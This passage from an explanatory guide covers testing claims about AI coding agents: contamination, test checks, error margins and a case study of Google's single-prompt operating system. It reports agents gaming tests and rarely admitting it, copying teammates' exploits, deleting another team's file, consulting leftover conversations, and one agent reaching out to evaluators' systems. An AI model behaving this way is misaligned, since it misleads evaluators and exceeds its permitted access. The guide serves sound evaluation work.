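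Telling a model not to use its memory doesn't solve the problem, because the model may not know where an idea came from. Benchmark developers can instead write new tasks, as von Arx and colleagues did, or use vulnerabilities fixed after the model's training ended. They can also alter existing tasks. Endor Labs and the SusVibes team are exploring ways to rename functions and variables, reorganise files and change comments without affecting what the program does. If a model does much worse on the altered versions, its original score probably depended on memory. But a model may still recognise an altered project, and the tests for each altered task need the same checks as those for a new one.

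### Finding the cause of a false result

The submitted code often doesn't reveal why a result is false. For example, a ReLU kernel that returns its input unchanged could be a careless mistake or a deliberate response to a test that uses only positive numbers. The score is wrong in both cases, but the repair depends on the cause:

| Cause | Evidence to look for | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental error | The result changes with another input, machine or software version, and the log shows no attempt to get around the test | Correct the check and rescore every submission |
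| Exploitation | The log shows the agent reading or changing something it should have left alone | Discard the run, then put the file or permission out of reach |
| Contamination | The code contains details that aren't in the task or the project | Use new or altered tasks |

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's tests, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI searches the logs with a language model and also reviews them by hand. It treats the automatic count as a minimum because the search can miss cases.

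A faulty task can also lead a model to cheat. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave agents programming problems, some of which had ambiguous descriptions. For some of these, the tests arbitrarily accepted only one of several valid answers, or even accepted only an answer that contradicted the problem. Agents cheated much more often on these problems, which were very hard to pass honestly. In an extreme case, AISI accidentally made a task impossible, and the agent set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. It makes sense to check that a task is solvable before blaming the model.

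Exploits can spread when agents see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Labelling the cheat as rejected didn't stop most agents from copying it. A harness that shows agents earlier solutions should therefore leave out those that contain exploits.

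### How often current models cheat

Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes figures from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
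|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table could be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for that. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

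Gray Swan's rates include behaviour other than false passes, so they don't show the share of false passes on a coding benchmark. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates also depend on the tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's cybersecurity tests. These figures don't show how much of the difference from Gray Swan's results comes from newer models and how much from different tasks.

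A benchmark can be contaminated even when the model rarely cheats. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in only 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but Endor Labs removed 63 of the model's SusVibes solutions because it had recalled the published fixes.

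## How to test a claim about a model

A test that guards against these faults need not cost much. Haynes puts the cost of running Claude Fable 5.1 once on all 200 SusVibes tasks at $672. Having people read the 156 solutions that worked would cost more: $7,800, at half an hour each and $100 an hour. It makes sense to spend that time before the run, on tests that can check any number of programs. The steps below are in the order a tester would do them.

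### 1. Fix the claim

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for that model, offers web apps "directly from a prompt". Hardly any result could contradict that phrase, because it doesn't specify how often the apps work, who might attack them or how fast they should run. A testable claim needs details like these, shown here for an agent that writes file-handling endpoints:

| Detail | Example |
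|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable 5.2 at one stated reasoning effort |
| Harness | One exact version of Claude Code, no internet access, 40-minute limit |
| Request | The full text, with no mention of security |
| Attempts | One session per task, no human help |
| Attacks | For the ZIP task: path traversal, a highly compressed file, 100,000 empty files |
| Baseline | A secure reference solution, timed on an archive of 100,000 small files |
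| Success | Passes the functional tests, resists every attack, takes at most 1.2 times as long as the baseline |
| Score | Successes divided by all tasks |

Settings and the harness can both change the result. The scores in OpenAI's announcement are the best that each model reached at any reasoning effort, so a user who keeps one setting may get lower scores. Compagna reported that Claude Fable 5's joint pass rate on SusVibes was 19% in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor. The harness version should be recorded too. When Endor Labs compared Claude Fable 5.1 with two older models, it ran all three in Claude Code but used a later release for the newest model.

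Before seeing any scores, the tester also has to decide whether a fix recalled from training counts, because that choice can determine which model wins. Compagna gives the September 2026 scores both ways. Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 46.4% to 41.3% if recalled fixes count, but trails it by 32.4% to 37.4% if they don't.

### 2. Choose unseen tasks

The tasks should resemble the requests the claim is about. LSCBench and CASE-Bench, for example, cover risky code rather than everyday work. A company testing a model for its own work could draw 100 tasks at random from last year's private change requests. Drawing at random keeps the tester from favouring tasks that suit a particular answer.

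Private code also makes recall unlikely. With public code, testing the model on altered copies of the tasks can help reveal recall. When Yu and colleagues altered 40 CASE-Bench tasks, the joint pass rate differed by at most 1.6 points, so exact recall probably had little effect on their results.

The number of tasks limits how precise the score can be, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. At a pass rate near 25%, the margin is about 8.5 points with 100 tasks and about 4.2 points with 400.

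### 3. Check the tests

Before any model runs, the tests should give the right result for a vulnerable program, a secure one, a second secure one written independently, and one that does nothing. Without the last check, a program can pass by doing nothing. Zhu's *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 35%. Some customers in that benchmark ask for refunds they can't have, so an agent that does nothing correctly withholds them.

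It also helps to reproduce a published result before producing a new one. Endor Labs first repeated four of the original SusVibes experiments. According to Compagna, its functional pass rates came within 6 points of the published ones and its joint rates within 3. A much larger difference would have suggested a fault in the harness.

### 4. Run every task and keep the failures

Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a container that won't start. Yu and colleagues repeat those runs, but never repeat a run because of the code it produced. All other runs should count. Wu and colleagues score a missing result as a failure, and note that Claude Fable 5 lost some attempts because Anthropic's safety system rejected them. Counting these as failures is fair when the claim is about the first attempt, because a user whose request is refused gets no program.

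If an agent runs out of time, the harness should test whatever code the agent has written. Fifteen of Claude Fable 5's SusVibes runs in June 2026 exceeded the 40-minute limit, but Compagna reports that four of them still produced working code, and that the code from two of those four was also secure. Dropping such runs can raise a score. An agent that succeeds on 30 of 100 tasks and times out on 15 has a pass rate of 30%, or about 35% if the timeouts are excluded.

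Readers can sometimes tell from a percentage whether tasks were left out. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37.4% on SusVibes, which has 200 tasks, but 37.4% of 200 is 74.8, which isn't a whole number. The score fits the 179 tasks that remain after the over-strict ones are removed, since 67 of 179 is 37.4%. The June figures for Claude Fable 5, 59.8% and 19.0%, fit the same total, with 107 and 34 successes.

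One pair of percentages may not be enough to show how many tasks were used. Claude Fable 5.1's 87.2% and 37.4% would also fit 187 tasks, with 163 and 70 successes. But no whole number of successes out of 187 gives the 82.1% reported for GPT-6 Astra, while 147 out of 179 does.

A model with 67 successes scores 33.5% if the total is 200 tasks, but 37.4% if the total is 179. Two models with the same number of successes could therefore appear almost four points apart if their scores used different totals.

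### 5. Apply every test to the same program

Separate scores for security and speed give only a range for the share of programs that meet both conditions. The share can be no higher than the smaller of the two percentages and no lower than their sum minus 100%, or zero if that result is negative. If 25% of the programs work and are secure and 60% are fast enough, the range is 0% to 25%. If 90% were fast enough, it would be 15% to 25%. Multiplying the two percentages gives the right share only if speed and security are unrelated, which they often aren't.

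The harness can avoid this uncertainty by keeping one row per attempt, with a column for each test, and counting the attempts that pass every test. Timing tests and attack tests may need separate builds, because a sanitizer slows the program down. Both builds must come from the same submitted source code, with no edits between tests.

### 6. Investigate surprising successes

Some successes need a closer look, such as a program that runs faster than the hardware allows, an agent that finishes a large task in a few steps, or a pass on a test that requires a name the model could not have guessed. The agent's log is often the only record of where an answer came from. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) calls studying these logs the only way to verify that an evaluation measures what it is supposed to, which is too strong because clean workspaces and new tasks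 also help.

On long runs, a monitor can catch problems earlier. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends using a second agent to watch the first and flag anomalies as they happen.

If reviewers check only suspicious successes, their corrections can only lower the score. They should also read a random sample of ordinary passes and failures, ideally without knowing which model wrote the code. Some of the failures may be good programs that a faulty test rejected.

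### 7. Calculate the uncertainty

A pass rate would change somewhat with a different set of similar tasks. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded on 67 of 179 tasks, or 37.4%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.374 × 0.626 / 179), or 7.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 30% to 45%. The Wilson interval, which works slightly better for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, is 31% to 45%. Both intervals account only for chance, not for bad tests or recalled answers.

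The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but LSCBench's 450 tasks come in groups of three that test the same vulnerability. If all the tasks were independent, Claude Fable 5's joint rate of 25.1% would have a margin of 4.0 points. The model would also have succeeded on all three tasks for about 0.251³, or 1.6%, of the 150 vulnerabilities, which is two or three, but it did so for 18.

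Related tasks widen the margin of error by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of tasks in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With three tasks per group and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is √2 and the margin grows from 4.0 to 5.7 points. The 450 tasks then give only as much information as 225 independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, since the beta-binomial, a standard model of grouped results, would predict about 18 vulnerabilities with three successes.

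Groups can also differ in size. Six projects supply 67 of CASE-Bench's 145 tasks, so Yu and colleagues use a *cluster bootstrap*. They draw 51 projects at random from the benchmark's 51, allowing repeats, and calculate the pass rate on those projects' tasks. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the prompts that showed only the unfinished file, the interval was 9.3% to 16.2%. Treating all 2,610 answers as independent would have given 11.3% to 13.9%, which is far too narrow.

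Repeated attempts at one task are related in the same way. *Transect* (2026) points out that long agent tests are so expensive that evaluators can afford few repetitions. If the budget covers 300 runs and enough validated tasks exist, 300 tasks with one attempt each will usually give a more precise average than 100 tasks with three. Evaluators still need repeated attempts to measure how consistent an agent is on a particular task.

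A perfect record needs an interval too, even though the first formula gives a margin of zero. If the true rate of flaws is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. For 50 trials and a rate of 6%, this is 0.94^50, or about 5%. A tester who finds no flaw in 50 programs therefore can't rule out a rate of almost 6%. A shortcut for this calculation, the *rule of three*, puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n trials without a flaw. Showing that fewer than 1% of programs are flawed would take about 300 such trials.

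The rule also applies to audits. If reviewers read 50 randomly chosen passes and find no false ones, up to about 6% of all the passes could still be false. Fifty clean attempts at one ZIP endpoint also don't show how well the model would handle a login page.

### 8. Compare models task by task

When two models attempt the same tasks, those that both solve or both fail can't show which is better. Only the others can. Claude Fable 5 produced secure, working code for 113 LSCBench tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol for 111:

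| | GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds | GPT-5.6 Sol fails |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 succeeds | 62 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 fails | 49 | 288 |

If the models were equally good, each should win about half of the 100 tasks on which they differ. The actual split, 51 to 49, is very close to that. The difference between the models is 0.4 points, with a margin of error of 4.4 points before allowing for related tasks. Comparing the two pass rates as if they came from separate sets of tasks would give a margin of 5.6 points.

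The result is clearer for Claude Fable 5 in Cursor and Claude Code, where the split was about 25 to 7. If you tossed a fair coin 32 times, you would get a split at least that uneven about one time in 500.

Totals alone may not be enough for this comparison. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded on 67 SusVibes tasks and Claude Opus 5 on 58. If Fable 5.1 solved every task that Opus 5 did, the tasks that only one model solved would split 9 to 0, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. If the two models solved entirely different tasks, the split would be 67 to 58, which chance could easily produce. Endor Labs' percentages fit both cases, so a reader needs the result for each task.

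Even results for the same tasks can be hard to compare. Endor Labs ran Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 in both Cursor and Claude Code, which helps separate the model's effect from the harness's. But Compagna (2026) warns that other factors distort a direct comparison of their pass rates.

The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely at least one is to look significant by luck. With 18 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level is 60%. Yu and colleagues planned their 18 main comparisons in advance and used the Holm correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/18, or about 0.003, and relaxes the limit slightly for each subsequent result. They also decided beforehand that differences under 3 points were too small to matter in practice.

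A study can also be too small to detect a real difference. Yu and colleagues calculated that their study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.6 points, so they don't treat a nonsignificant result as proof that two methods are equal.

### 9. Publish the evidence

To check the result, someone else needs the full request, the model and harness versions, the submitted code, the logs, the tests and the outcome of every task. The report should also give the number of trial runs, the cost and the test's known weaknesses. Zhu found that developers did not acknowledge weaknesses in the design and implementation of 80% of the benchmarks examined.

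Later models may train on published tasks, so testers can release most of the tasks and keep some private for the next comparison.

### An operating system from a single prompt

On 19 May 2026, Google announced that agents in its coding product Antigravity 2.0 had built a working operating system "from a single prompt". Google (2026) said the system could run FreeDoom, a free version of the video game Doom. Google didn't claim that the system was secure or fast, but the announcement shows how much a claim of one-shot success can leave unanswered.

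In the week of the launch, independent researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues examined what the company had disclosed. Their analysis, *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, identified many of the gaps in this table. The rows on security and speed come from applying the procedure above.

| Detail | Disclosed | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model and harness | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 93 subagents, the role of each type | The agents' exact instructions |
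| Request | A description of the task | The text of the prompt |
| Attempts | One earlier success, which Google rejected | The total number of runs |
| Human help | No guidance or corrections | Whether anyone restarted or approved anything |
| Correctness | The game ran, and several features were absent | Tests that others could run |
| Security | No sandboxing (isolation of programs from one another) | Any attack |
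| Speed | Nothing | A baseline and running times |
| Originality | Measures against cheating | A comparison with existing systems |
| Evidence | A short video, 15,314 model calls, a cost of $916.92 | The code and the logs |

Rabanser and colleagues call the "single prompt" claim misleading because Google also mentions prompts of "many thousands of lines". Google mentions these prompts when describing how it organised the agents, so they may be standing instructions rather than the user's request. The claim would then be literally true, but the instructions could still include a lot of help with this particular task. Google offered the same agent team to subscribers of its $200-a-month plan, so outsiders could try it on their own requests.

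Surprising results need investigation. The system's first complete build finished suspiciously quickly, and Google found that the agents had consulted conversations left over from earlier runs. It rejected the build, added safeguards and started again. Google deserves credit for reporting this, but the episode also confirms that the published run wasn't the first. Google doesn't report how many other runs there were or what people changed between them.

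Even if the published run had been the only one, it would be weak evidence of reliability. One success can't rule out a success rate as low as 5%, because an agent with that rate would still succeed on one attempt in 20. Publishing only the best of several runs would weaken the evidence further.

The lack of a comparison with existing code matters because small operating systems are a common student project, as Google notes, and many are public. Rabanser and colleagues still see the project as evidence that agents can work productively for a long time without getting stuck, which seems fair if Google's account of the run is accurate. But the project isn't evidence that the next prompt will produce a working or secure system.

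Repeating a $900 project hundreds of times is rarely practical, so *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* recommends that developers of such demonstrations specify exactly what they are testing, analyse the logs and record when, why and how people intervened.

Some of Google's other claims about its agent teams are easier to check. Google reports that agents contributed speed improvements to the open-source libraries Eigen and ParlayHash, including twice the insertion rate in ParlayHash with 25% less memory. Anyone can download the versions from before and after the change and time them.

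### A checklist for readers who can't rerun the test

1. Which model, reasoning effort and harness produced the result? A score from a different combination may not carry over.
2. How many tasks were there, and how many attempts at each? Without both numbers, nobody can calculate a margin of error.
3. Do the percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks? If not, some tasks are probably missing from the total.
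4. What happened to timeouts, refusals and excluded tasks? Count them as failures to see how far the score could fall.
5. Which attacks did the code resist? "No vulnerabilities found" by a scanner is much weaker evidence than a list of failed exploits.
6. Faster than what, and on which input? The speed figure should come from the same programs as the security figure.
7. Could the model have found or remembered the answers? Old public tasks need evidence that it didn't.
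8. Who ran the test, and can outsiders see the code and logs? If the seller ran it and published only a video, treat the claim as a demonstration that something happened once.
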